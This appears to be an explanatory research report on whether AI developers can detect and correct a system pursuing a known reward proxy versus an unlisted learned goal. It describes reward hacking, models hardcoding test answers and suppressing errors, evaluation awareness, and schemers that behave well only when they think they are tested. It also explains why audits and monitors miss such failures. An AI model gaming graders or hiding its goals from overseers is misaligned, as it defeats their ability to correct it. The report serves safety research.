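# Detecting and correcting an unknown learned goal compared with a known reward proxy

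## The two cases and what noticing and fixing involve

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do (the *intended objective*), but they can usually measure something close to it. The *reward proxy* is the measurable signal that stands in for the intended objective, such as the number of software tests passed or a rater's score. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *grader* is the program, model or person that does the scoring, in training or in later testing.

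A system trained in this way can go wrong by pursuing the reward proxy where it differs from what developers intended, or by pursuing another goal that happened to go along with reward during training and that nobody listed beforehand. Developers can name and query the reward proxy, which makes it a *known proxy*, though they may not know all its flaws. They would first have to discover the other goal. No experiment seems to have put both cases through the same test, so any claim that the known proxy is easier to catch and fix before release has to rest on separate evidence about each. Defining terms carefully helps in comparing that evidence.

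### How reward shapes a system

Policy-gradient methods are a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the simplest of them, the system gives each action *a* in a situation *s* a probability π(a|s). After an action earns reward R, training shifts the system's parameters in proportion to R · ∇ log π(a|s), where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. Reward is only a multiplier in this formula, so it strengthens whatever computation led to the action without giving the system a description of reward to aim at.

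*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that are active when it arrives. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's active computations are then mostly about trash, so those are the ones strengthened. If the robot later learns that the button causes reward, it has no history of reinforced button-seeking and no particular motive to press it. In Turner's view, selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, because training selects just as hard for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but humans mostly do not pursue it.

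The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean a system that reliably chooses reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward, and a note added in 2023 restricts the argument to policy-gradient training. The essay also did not analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured *reward-seeking*, meaning the choice of actions according to what the system believes the grader rewards, in a real model. Reward can therefore become the goal, though this does not happen automatically.

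*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which training uses to select a system, from the mesa-objective, which a system that itself runs a search uses to select its outputs. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" score identically. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives call for different behaviour. Any situation in which two such objectives call for different behaviour is a *discriminating test*.

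More training data does not necessarily determine which goal the system has. In another of their examples, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and reward depends on the lamp. In principle, the delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button press. But a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training based only on behavior does not distinguish between them.

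Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the intended objective and the base objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. Pursuing a known proxy is therefore an outer failure, and pursuing an unlisted goal is an inner one. However, their mesa-objective is defined by a system's internal workings, and developers can rarely observe it directly. Here, *learned goal* has a weaker meaning, which is whatever outcome the trained system's behaviour steers towards. An *unknown learned goal* is one that is neither the intended objective nor the reward proxy and that nobody listed beforehand.

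Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also define goals by behaviour, without assuming inner desires. *Goal misgeneralization*, the usual source of unknown learned goals, occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Under their definition, the system must still be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there must fit a different goal. An agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always there meets this definition, but a system that merely breaks down does not. In *reward hacking*, by contrast, a system scores well in a way its developers did not intend.

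### An invented coding agent

An invented example will make the contrast easier to hold on to. Developers train a coding agent to repair software and reward it for each test that the repaired program passes. In the training tasks, an error message on the screen nearly always meant a failing test. Two versions of the agent could come out of this:

- The *test-passer* pursues passing tests.
- The *error-hider* has learned to keep error messages out of sight.

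Both versions properly fix an ordinary bug, since a real repair passes the tests and also removes the error message. They differ when a program should raise an error on bad input and a test checks for this. The test-passer makes the program raise the error, while the error-hider suppresses it and loses the reward. If a test requires an incorrect result, the test-passer supplies that result, whereas an agent with the intended objective would report the faulty test.

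Real coding models do things that resemble both cases. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* describes a typical model-written function that queries a database for a number, catches any failure, logs a warning and returns zero. This is bad code because a zero from a broken connection looks like a real zero, but it is more likely to pass the tests than code that crashes. The taxonomy of coding-assistant failures in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) includes a similar category, in which the assistant masks an error or a failing test without fixing the bug. Neither source establishes which goal lies behind the behaviour, and either version of the invented agent might write that function.

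### Three senses of "known"

In this report, calling a proxy "known" means only that the developers can read its scoring code and run it on any output.

Calling a reward proxy "known" may also mean knowing where its formula goes wrong, which is much harder than knowing the formula itself. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems scored by tests, was checked unusually carefully: three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that flaws remained, and that the company later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. Leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar search for flaws there.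 These are benchmarks, not training rewards, but the tests used in training are unlikely to have far fewer flaws.

Correct tests can also fail to cover something that matters. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of code-repair agents on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. Checks based mainly on passing tests and language-model review were not enough to detect them. The tasks were chosen for their relevance to security, so the failure rate is weak evidence about coding in general.

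Finally, "known" may mean that the developers know the system pursues the proxy, which they cannot learn from the formula. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a coding agent much like the invented one, whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate outputs). An agent with any of several quite different motives would earn the maximum reward. It might seek reward itself. It might have some long-term aim and seek a high score because that brings influence after release. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits, each fitted to one part of training. If some tests are wrong, an agent with the intended motive will score lower than one that satisfies the wrong tests too.

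Knowing that a reward proxy has a flaw does not show that the system exploits it. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning various hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. Conversely, developers might establish that an agent is trying to pass tests but not know which tests are wrong.

Even "pursues the reward" is slightly imprecise. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that the reward process has many parts: the data collected about the behaviour, the evaluation, the stored number, and the update to the model. These normally change together during training. An agent able to edit the stored number could break that connection, and its behaviour would then depend on which part it pursued. By stipulation, the test-passer pursues passing tests, not the stored number.

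### Noticing, diagnosing, correcting, verifying

"Catching" a bad goal covers several pieces of work, and success at one does not carry the others with it.

Noticing means that someone sees the system misbehave and recognises the misbehaviour. This requires a situation in which the misbehaviour occurs and a check that flags it. Reward hacking by definition gets a high score from the training grader, so the check has to come from elsewhere, such as a *held-out grader*, an accurate check that developers keep out of training for this purpose. When developers have no particular fault in mind, they can commission an *alignment audit*, an open-ended investigation of whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours.

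Diagnosing means working out which learned goal produced the observed behaviour. Someone can notice the swallowed database error, for example, without knowing which goal led to it. Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, complains that people observe reward hacking in current models without asking what motivates it, even though identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour after release. A model can hack without thinking about reward at all. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests out of narrow habit. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave impeccably when it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

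The fault can also lie in a belief rather than a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that an agent penalised for refusing to hardcode the answer to a wrong test might come to believe that its developers want it to hardcode. Convincingly telling the agent that they do not would distinguish it from one that simply pursues passing tests.

Sometimes it is unclear which of the two failures has occurred. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as a case of goal misgeneralization because it gave informative answers to harmful questions. But during training its raters were instructed to put helpfulness first, so some might have scored those answers highly. The goal misgeneralized if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal; otherwise, the model was doing what the reward proxy rewarded.

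Correcting means changing the system so that it stops the unwanted behaviour, typically by repairing the reward or by further training on the cases found. Developers can attempt this without a diagnosis, but the problem may return in another form. For example, if they penalise code that suppresses errors, a system that learned to pass tests may find another way to pass the same tests, and one that learned to hide errors may start sending error messages to a file that nobody opens.

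Verifying a correction means establishing that the goal has changed, not just the behaviour in the situations the developers examined. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that developers who train against close variants of their own evaluations may instil a new drive to behave well in evaluations. A convincing check therefore needs situations that the developers did not use in the correction.

Researchers seldom have an ordinary model's true goal to compare their findings against, so they often practise these steps on a *model organism*, a model they have deliberately given a fault. One way to make or probe such a model is *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model further on invented articles and papers until it treats their claims as true, for example that graders reward a particular style of code.

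### Whether the system understands that it is under test

The discussion so far applies to a system that does not respond to being examined by its developers. A system may respond, however, and this could matter as much as which goal it has.

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They clearly have the ability, but the benchmark by design does not measure whether they think about evaluation unprompted or act on it.

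The link between detecting a test and acting on it seems weak, at least in smaller models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 openly available models, of which 24 detected tests better than chance. Only one of 15 correlations among their measures of detection, behaviour and control was significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do.

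A system also needs a reason to act on what it has understood. For a reward-seeker the reason is plain, since the grader's verdict is what it is after. For a system with some other goal, Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions:

1. Its objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
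3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

They illustrate this with an agent that runs five times on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is corner B. Only the first two runs can lead to modification. If it heads for B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that an advanced system that does what its designers intend and one that conceals an undesired goal would behave alike throughout training.

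Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases. The names in italics are the nearest classes in Carlsmith's taxonomy.

| | Does not act on being under test | Understands that it is under test and has reason to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Known proxy** | The test-passer satisfies every test it meets, wrong ones included, whoever is watching. *Training saint* | The test-passer works out which checks count towards its score and serves those. *Reward-on-the-episode seeker* |
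| **Unknown learned goal** | The error-hider suppresses messages wherever they appear, including in the developers' own tests. *Misgeneralized non-training-gamer* | The error-hider leaves messages visible in what it takes to be a test, so that nobody retrains it, and hides them in real use. *Schemer* |

The fit with Carlsmith's classes is approximate. A "training saint" directly pursues whatever the reward process specifies, so it behaves well only if the specification is good. A "schemer" performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, but the error-hider in the last cell doesn't need such a strategy. Real systems may also mix motives, or act on signs of a test in some contexts and not in others.

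The boundary between the two right-hand cells is the hardest to observe. Højmark and colleagues call a system reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses that approval to protect another objective. Here, the second kind of system counts as having an unknown learned goal, though its behaviour under test may look exactly like pursuit of the known proxy.

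## What a clean test result can and cannot rule out

A clean test result is a set of trials in which nobody saw a failure. It is evidence against a goal only if that goal would probably have caused a failure that somebody would have recognised. For some pairs of goals, training can never provide such evidence.

### Goals that training behaviour cannot separate

Write π_G(a|h) for the probability that a system with goal G takes action *a* after history *h*, the history being everything that has happened so far. Suppose that goals G and G′ give the same probabilities after every history that occurs in training. The probability of the whole training record D is a product of these terms and of terms for how the environment responds, which do not depend on the goal. D is therefore equally probable under both goals, and Bayes' rule gives

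P(G | D) / P(G′ | D) = P(G) / P(G′).

If two possible goals would make a system act the same way throughout training, observing that behaviour does not change the odds between them. A longer record does not help, because each further step is equally likely under both goals. The reward does not help either, because the same behaviour receives the same reward. Any judgement about which goal is more likely must therefore rest on a prior view of which goals training tends to produce. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because they depend on simpler features.

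Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has the same difficulty. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds. Representational unidentifiability is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the agent was never observed in a situation where the possible reward functions would lead to different behaviour. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls and observing the agent again can show which of these is true.

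Ambiguity of the second kind does not always matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some of it remains even with infinite data, but is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended application. It becomes a problem when the application includes events that could not happen where the data came from, because the data do not constrain the rewards for those events.

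All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Any behaviour then fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily fix this, and neither does preferring simple explanations, because an agent that competently pursues a reward is about as simple as one that has the opposite reward and an exactly reversed planner.

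The argument was about human preferences, but it doesn't require the agent to be human. Defining a learned goal by behaviour avoids the problem by assuming that the agent is competent, but this misclassifies some agents. For example, developers might mistake a coding agent that has the intended objective but handles errors badly for one that aims to hide them.

### What naming the proxy buys

If we assume the agent is competent, well-chosen environments can reveal a lot about its goal. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed list of *d* states and watch the agent act optimally in each. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst,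 and the experimenter adjusts the odds to estimate that state's value. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error. For 1,024 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough.

The test covers only the states on the experimenter's list. If the experimenter never thought of "an error message is visible" as a feature of the world, they would not build a choice around it, and the 27 environments would leave that part of the agent's goal untested.

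When the reward proxy is known, testers can start by asking whether the system pursues the intended objective or the proxy. They can then look for a situation in which the action that scores best on the proxy scores badly on the intended objective. For the invented coding agent, they can use a task whose test requires a wrong result. They can write this faulty test themselves, so they don't have to know which of their real training tests are faulty.

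*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as any goal that mostly matches the true goal in training, whether or not anyone has named it. The paper calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the true goal.

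A few distinguishing levels in training are not enough to remove the wrong goal. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels distinguish the goals, and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can meet this stopping condition, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and so at most α on average. For example, if one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals, training that allows an average shortfall of 0.001 can produce a policy that still pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

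They also offer a way to search for a goal without naming it first. An adversary picks the levels where the system's return falls furthest below the best achievable return (a gap called regret), and the system continues training on those levels. In theory, this finds levels that distinguish goals nobody listed, which answers the claim that unknown goals are untestable. But it requires a reliable reward in the levels where the goals diverge. If the only reward available is the proxy, the search can expose a system that learned to hide errors but not one that learned to pass tests, because the second system has zero regret when measured by the proxy.

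A discriminating test also separates only goals that would lead to different behaviour in that test. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level in the coin game, they found that their agent was not steering towards the coin. They could not tell from this whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end, so they had to run further experiments, which favoured "right".

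### A small Bayesian example

Suppose the developers give the coding agent three tasks, each with a test that demands a wrong result and prints no error message when it fails. An agent with the intended objective reports the faulty test 90% of the time, and a test-passer reports it 10% of the time. Each report multiplies the odds in favour of the intended objective over the test-passer's by 9, so three reports multiply them by 729. Suppose also that the error-hider behaves just like an agent with the intended objective when there is no error message to hide.

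| Goal | Two goals listed, before | After three reports | Error-hider also listed, before | After three reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | 50% | 99.9% | 45% | 81.7% |
| Test-passer | 50% | 0.1% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Error-hider | 0% | 0% | 10% | 18.2% |

Clean results on three tasks almost rule out the test-passer. If the error-hider is not on the list, its probability is zero and no evidence can raise it. If it is on the list, the clean results raise its probability from 10% to 18%, because they almost eliminate the test-passer. The probability then stays at about 18%, however many more of the same tasks are run.

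Developers can fill in the last two columns only if they have thought of the error-hider. Otherwise they might reserve 10% of their probability for "some other goal", which is more honest than reserving nothing. But "some other goal" implies no particular behaviour in any test, so they have no principled way to update that 10%. A strange result could prompt them to add a specific hypothesis, but a clean result gives them no reason to.

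### How many trials

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it, n must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

Suppose the test-passer games one in 20 faulty tests. (A consistent test-passer would game nearly all of them, so this one is harder to catch.) Testers who use only faulty tests need 59 trials for a 95% chance of catching it. If one ordinary task in 5,000 contains a faulty test, the same system fails in one ordinary task in 100,000, and testers who sample ordinary tasks need about 300,000 trials for the same chance. Targeted testing takes about 5,000 times fewer trials because every trial contains a faulty test, compared with one in 5,000 ordinary tasks. An equally efficient set of tests could exist for an unknown learned goal, but testers would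 not know what to put in it.

If *n* trials produce no failure, the failure rate could still be above zero, but its 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. So 59 clean targeted trials put the rate of gaming on faulty tests below roughly 5%, and 300,000 clean ordinary trials put the overall failure rate below one in 100,000.

Ordinary sampling before release is very unlikely to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, and a 95% chance would require 30 million. Such failures will still happen in use, because deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

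Testing only one answer per query can also mislead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most predictable answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

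Statisticians have ways of reaching rare events with fewer samples, but these depend on a description of the event:

- Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much likelier or less likely the original model was to produce it. This matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs a judge of harm and a direction in which to push the model.
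- Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to elicit a specified behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest few. Forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, repeatedly keep the most severe fraction of responses and sample again near the prompts that produced them. A tiny probability becomes a product of larger ones: three rounds that each keep the worst tenth reach the one-in-a-thousand level. The method needs a severity score that ranks even responses that have not yet failed.

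An investigator can often write such a judge or score for a named proxy, but not for "whatever else the model might have learned", which leaves plain sampling or open-ended search. Eshra and colleagues point out that adversarial search can find severe failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur under ordinary prompts.

### Whether the grader recognises the failure

The calculations so far assume that the grader flags every failure. If it flags each failure only with probability *s*, its sensitivity, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − ps)^n, and a run of *n* trials without a flag bounds the failure rate at about 3/(ns). At s = 0.1, the number of trials required rises from 59 to 598 for targeted trials and from 300,000 to 3 million for ordinary ones, and at s = 0 no number is enough.

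Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who meet a report of no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

Sensitivity is likely to be lower when nobody knows what the failure looks like. A reviewer checking for gamed tests can compare the code with the specification, but the error-hider's work may pass that check because code that swallows an error can look like ordinary defensive code. Telling the grader to flag anything odd would produce far more false alarms than real cases. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 contains about three failures, while a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good responses would raise about 3,000 false alarms. A grader needs a precise description of the failure to catch real cases while raising few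 false alarms.

The known proxy does not always have this advantage. If an unknown goal makes the model behave in ways that lower its reward, the training grader, which is already running, gives it a low score. For the test-passer, the training grader's sensitivity is zero, so the sample sizes above apply only to a held-out grader. Developers who know the proxy at least know what the held-out grader has to check.

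The bound from a clean audit can depend heavily on *s*, as an example from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* shows. In that paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues rerun past conversations with a new OpenAI model and look for problems. To get a bound from an audit that finds nothing new, they assume the audit would catch any new type of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 sampled items and an allowance for up to ten new types, this gives a detectable rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. If the audit instead had to recognise ten cases, and recognised only a tenth of those that occurred, the detectable rate would rise to about one in 3,500.

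### Assumptions that can fail

The formulas treat trials as independent. Suppose testers write 60 tasks by making six variants of each of ten templates, and the system treats all variants of a template alike. They effectively have ten trials, and ten clean trials only put an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. Targeted tests are especially prone to this problem, because one person's idea of the failure tends to shape all of them. But Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a failure rate measured on one wording is a poor guide to the rate on another.

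A bound on the failure rate in use also requires test inputs that resemble those in use. Jones and colleagues assume this explicitly for their forecasts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise the danger of a shift in which situations that distinguish between goals are rare in training and common afterwards. If these situations become 1,000 times as common, a clean record on training-like inputs supports a bound roughly 1,000 times weaker. Discriminating tests are less exposed to this problem because they can be quite artificial and still tell two listed goals apart, provided that the system pursues the same goal in them as elsewhere.

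That proviso is the most fragile assumption, and it applies to both cases. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that no behavioural test can distinguish two hypotheses about a system if they agree on everything the test can observe and differ only outside it. The proof nearly restates the definition, but the paper's toy example shows how easily this situation arises. An agent must cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the bridge, but only half the layouts in use do. One possible agent takes the safe route when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. A thousand clean crossings bound the failure rate at 0.3% on bridges with guardrails but provide no evidence about bridges without them. This can happen even if the agent has no concept of a test.

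Santos-Grueiro also bounds how far behaviour can differ between test and use. If the cues available to the system carry I nats of information about whether it is being tested or used (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the probability of any given action can differ by at most √(2I). Making tests look more like use therefore lowers this limit, whatever the system's goal. But cues that carry 0.005 nats still permit a difference of ten percentage points, and for rare failures, excluding a difference of one in 100,000 would require cues that carry no more than 0.00000000005 nats.

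## Arguments from what each kind of system has reason to do

Whether a system that recognises a test will act on that knowledge depends on what it stands to gain. Several researchers therefore suppose that a system has a certain goal, then work out how it would behave during testing, during retraining and after release. This approach can cover systems that nobody has built yet, but it relies on the assumption that a system pursues one goal consistently, and real systems probably have mixed motives.

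### Why a reward-seeker might give itself away

Alex Mallen argues in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that reward-seekers are easy to notice. His main example is a system that cares only about its reward in the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward, so it isn't necessarily a single conversation.

Mallen's later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, gives two reasons why such a system would reveal itself. First, it cannot wait, because the current episode is its only chance to get what it wants, whereas a schemer can behave well until people trust it with more power. Second, the reward-seeker is often too short-sighted to care what developers discover later, at least until they train it to care. If the invented test-passer is about to fail a task, it has good reason to try something blatant,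 such as overwriting the test file, because being retrained next week would not affect anything it cares about.

Mallen therefore expects developers to see strong evidence of a problem before a reward-seeker becomes dangerous. They might see it try to take control of its reward signal, or find that a held-out grader's scores differ from the training grader's. Experiments on earlier models might also reveal the tendency.

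Under his definition of an episode, confessions may also provide evidence. If developers train a system to confess to reward hacking, the confession earns its own reward and so belongs to a different episode from the hack. A pure reward-seeker would then lose nothing by confessing.

Mallen's claim has limits. Developers would learn that the system has some misaligned motive, but not necessarily that the motive is reward. Mallen also warns that the misbehaviour may never look bad enough to make anyone stop using the system. Current models already hardcode test answers and play down problems in their work, and people still use them.

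### Honest tests

An *honest test* offers a system what a reward-seeker wants and tells it the truth about the offer. Developers place the system in an isolated container, give it full control over its weights and training process, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The system can work out that doing this may stop the developers from releasing it. In theory, a system that cares only about current reward does it anyway, while one that wants to be released declines.

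The test works only if the system believes the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt as soon as it tries to take the reward, and then train against what it did. Suppose ordinary work would earn the system 0.7, the offer is worth 1, and an interruption would leave it with nothing. It should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 70% likely to be genuine. If it could set its reward to 100, a probability just above 0.7% would be enough, though such a large reward might make it more suspicious.

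Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the system to believe them, but he is not confident that either would work. Højmark and colleagues had the same problem when measuring reward-seeking. Models can be suspicious of claims in their prompts, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by finetuning instead. Training against the results of honest tests could make the problem worse, because if developers penalise a system for accepting an offer, it may learn to distrust the next one.

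A system that accepts the offer may still have a second motive. Mallen expects a reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power to accept too, because the immediate reward is so large. That interest could still lead it to undermine its developers when it sees little risk of discovery.

### Easier to redirect, but perhaps only on the surface

Mallen also argues that reward-seekers are easier to correct, a property he calls "learnability". Developers mainly need to change the system's beliefs about what earns reward, and it can then work out the new behaviour itself. For example, they could give the test-passer a few training tasks in which a reviewer rewards it for reporting a faulty test. It could then conclude that such reports now earn reward, and start reporting other kinds of faulty test.

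If the system trusts the description of the reward in its prompt, that description might be enough, without further training. Mallen thinks this trust would depend on the developers' record of honesty, because systems that keep learning after release would probably discover lies.

Developers have to weaken the simple error-hider's tendency to hide messages, because it has no belief about graders that they could correct in this way. They can't assume that training on one kind of message will change how it treats another.

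Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), see the same mechanism as a danger. A reward-seeker aims for the grader's approval, and alignment evaluations also have graders, so it may score well on the evaluations meant to detect it. Retraining may also change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards and leave its underlying preference intact.

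The two sides differ mostly on what counts as a correction. A system that quickly updates its beliefs about reward is convenient for developers who want better behaviour on work they can grade, but such an update leaves its goal unchanged. Mallen accepts that better reward signals would not align the system, and he expects reward-seekers to do good work only where somebody might check it.

The two kinds of system also call for different tests. A reward-seeker should pass an evaluation in which good behaviour clearly earns the higher score, and fail one in which cheating seems to earn it. Developers who run only the first type of evaluation could miss a reward-seeker that would immediately fail the second.

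The correction may also lapse after release, depending on how the system treats the possibility that it is still in training. Mallen describes two types:

- A *conditioning* reward-seeker acts as though it is in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. What it has learned about reward continues to guide it after release.
- A *non-conditioning* reward-seeker gives reward less weight as it becomes more confident that training is over. Its other motives then matter more, and these could be better or worse.

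There is some reason to expect the conditioning type, because the other type may make less effort during training whenever it wrongly thinks training has ended. But this pressure could be weak if, during training, the system is never as confident that it is in real use as it will be after release.

### When reward-seeking may serve another goal

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a co-author of the study by Højmark and colleagues, thinks that observers are too quick to call a model a mere reward-seeker. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from the end of its capability training, before its safety training. Observers commonly reacted to its reasoning by saying that it was pursuing only reward in the current episode, and that the results were therefore less concerning. Schoen answered that "we can't tell what it is".

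A system that seeks reward to protect some other goal would not have to think about that goal on every task. If seeking reward directly kept working during training, it could become a habit. The system's behaviour and most of its reasoning would then look the same as those of a system that wanted reward for its own sake.

An honest test is supposed to separate these two possibilities. Such tests were hard to interpret with this model because it reasoned at great length about what each environment was really for and what its developers wanted it to think they wanted. In one case, the researchers told it that people would review its reasoning if it exploited a hint, and it concluded that this was a bluff meant to scare it.

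One reply to Schoen is that crude cheating would be a foolish strategy for a system with a long-term goal, since it gives developers a reason to train the cheating away. Schoen answers that the risk may be small. The released version of o3 still hacked rewards, so a system could reasonably expect developers to release it despite such behaviour. Crude cheating is evidence against a hidden goal only if the system expects discovery to set back that goal.

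Schoen doubts that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, because it was not capable enough. The objection matters more for later models. Developers who see a model pursue reward have found a problem, but they have not ruled out a goal that would persist after they fix the reward.

### Unknown goals with and without a reason to hide

An error-hider that doesn't understand testing has no reason to conceal its goal, so it can be easier to catch than a reward-seeker that recognises evaluations and behaves well in them.

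However, the error-hider also has no reason to look for situations that would expose it. A reward-seeker searches for weaknesses in its grader, so it may encounter discriminating tests that its developers never designed. To expose the error-hider, someone must give it a task where hiding a message does harm, and then recognise the harm.

Under Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deception, set out earlier, an unknown goal gives a system reason to hide only if the system cares about what happens after its next update, understands that training could change it, and expects the threat of being changed to end. An error-hider that knows it is under test but cares only about the current screen doesn't meet the first condition, so it has no more reason to wait than a short-sighted reward-seeker does.

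Mallen's noticeability argument therefore depends more on how far ahead a system looks than on whether developers can name its goal. It also applies to any unknown goal that the system can satisfy within one episode. It is weaker for a reward-seeker that treats its whole deployment as one long episode, because that system might gain by waiting.

An *influence-seeker*, in Mallen's terms, wants to keep influencing how the AI behaves. One kind, the deployment influence-seeker, wants to be the system that does the work after release. It usually pursues high scores because they help a model get released, but it gives up reward when taking it would expose its motive, so it declines an honest test.

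Mallen has named influence-seeking as a goal distinct from both the intended objective and the reward proxy, so developers can add it to their list of possible goals. Naming it helps them less than naming the reward proxy does, because a task with a faulty test can expose a system that aims to pass tests, but an influence-seeker that recognises such a task does whatever it thinks will get it released.

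Mallen suggests that if some harmless form of influence would satisfy the system, developers could offer it in exchange for evidence of the system's motive.

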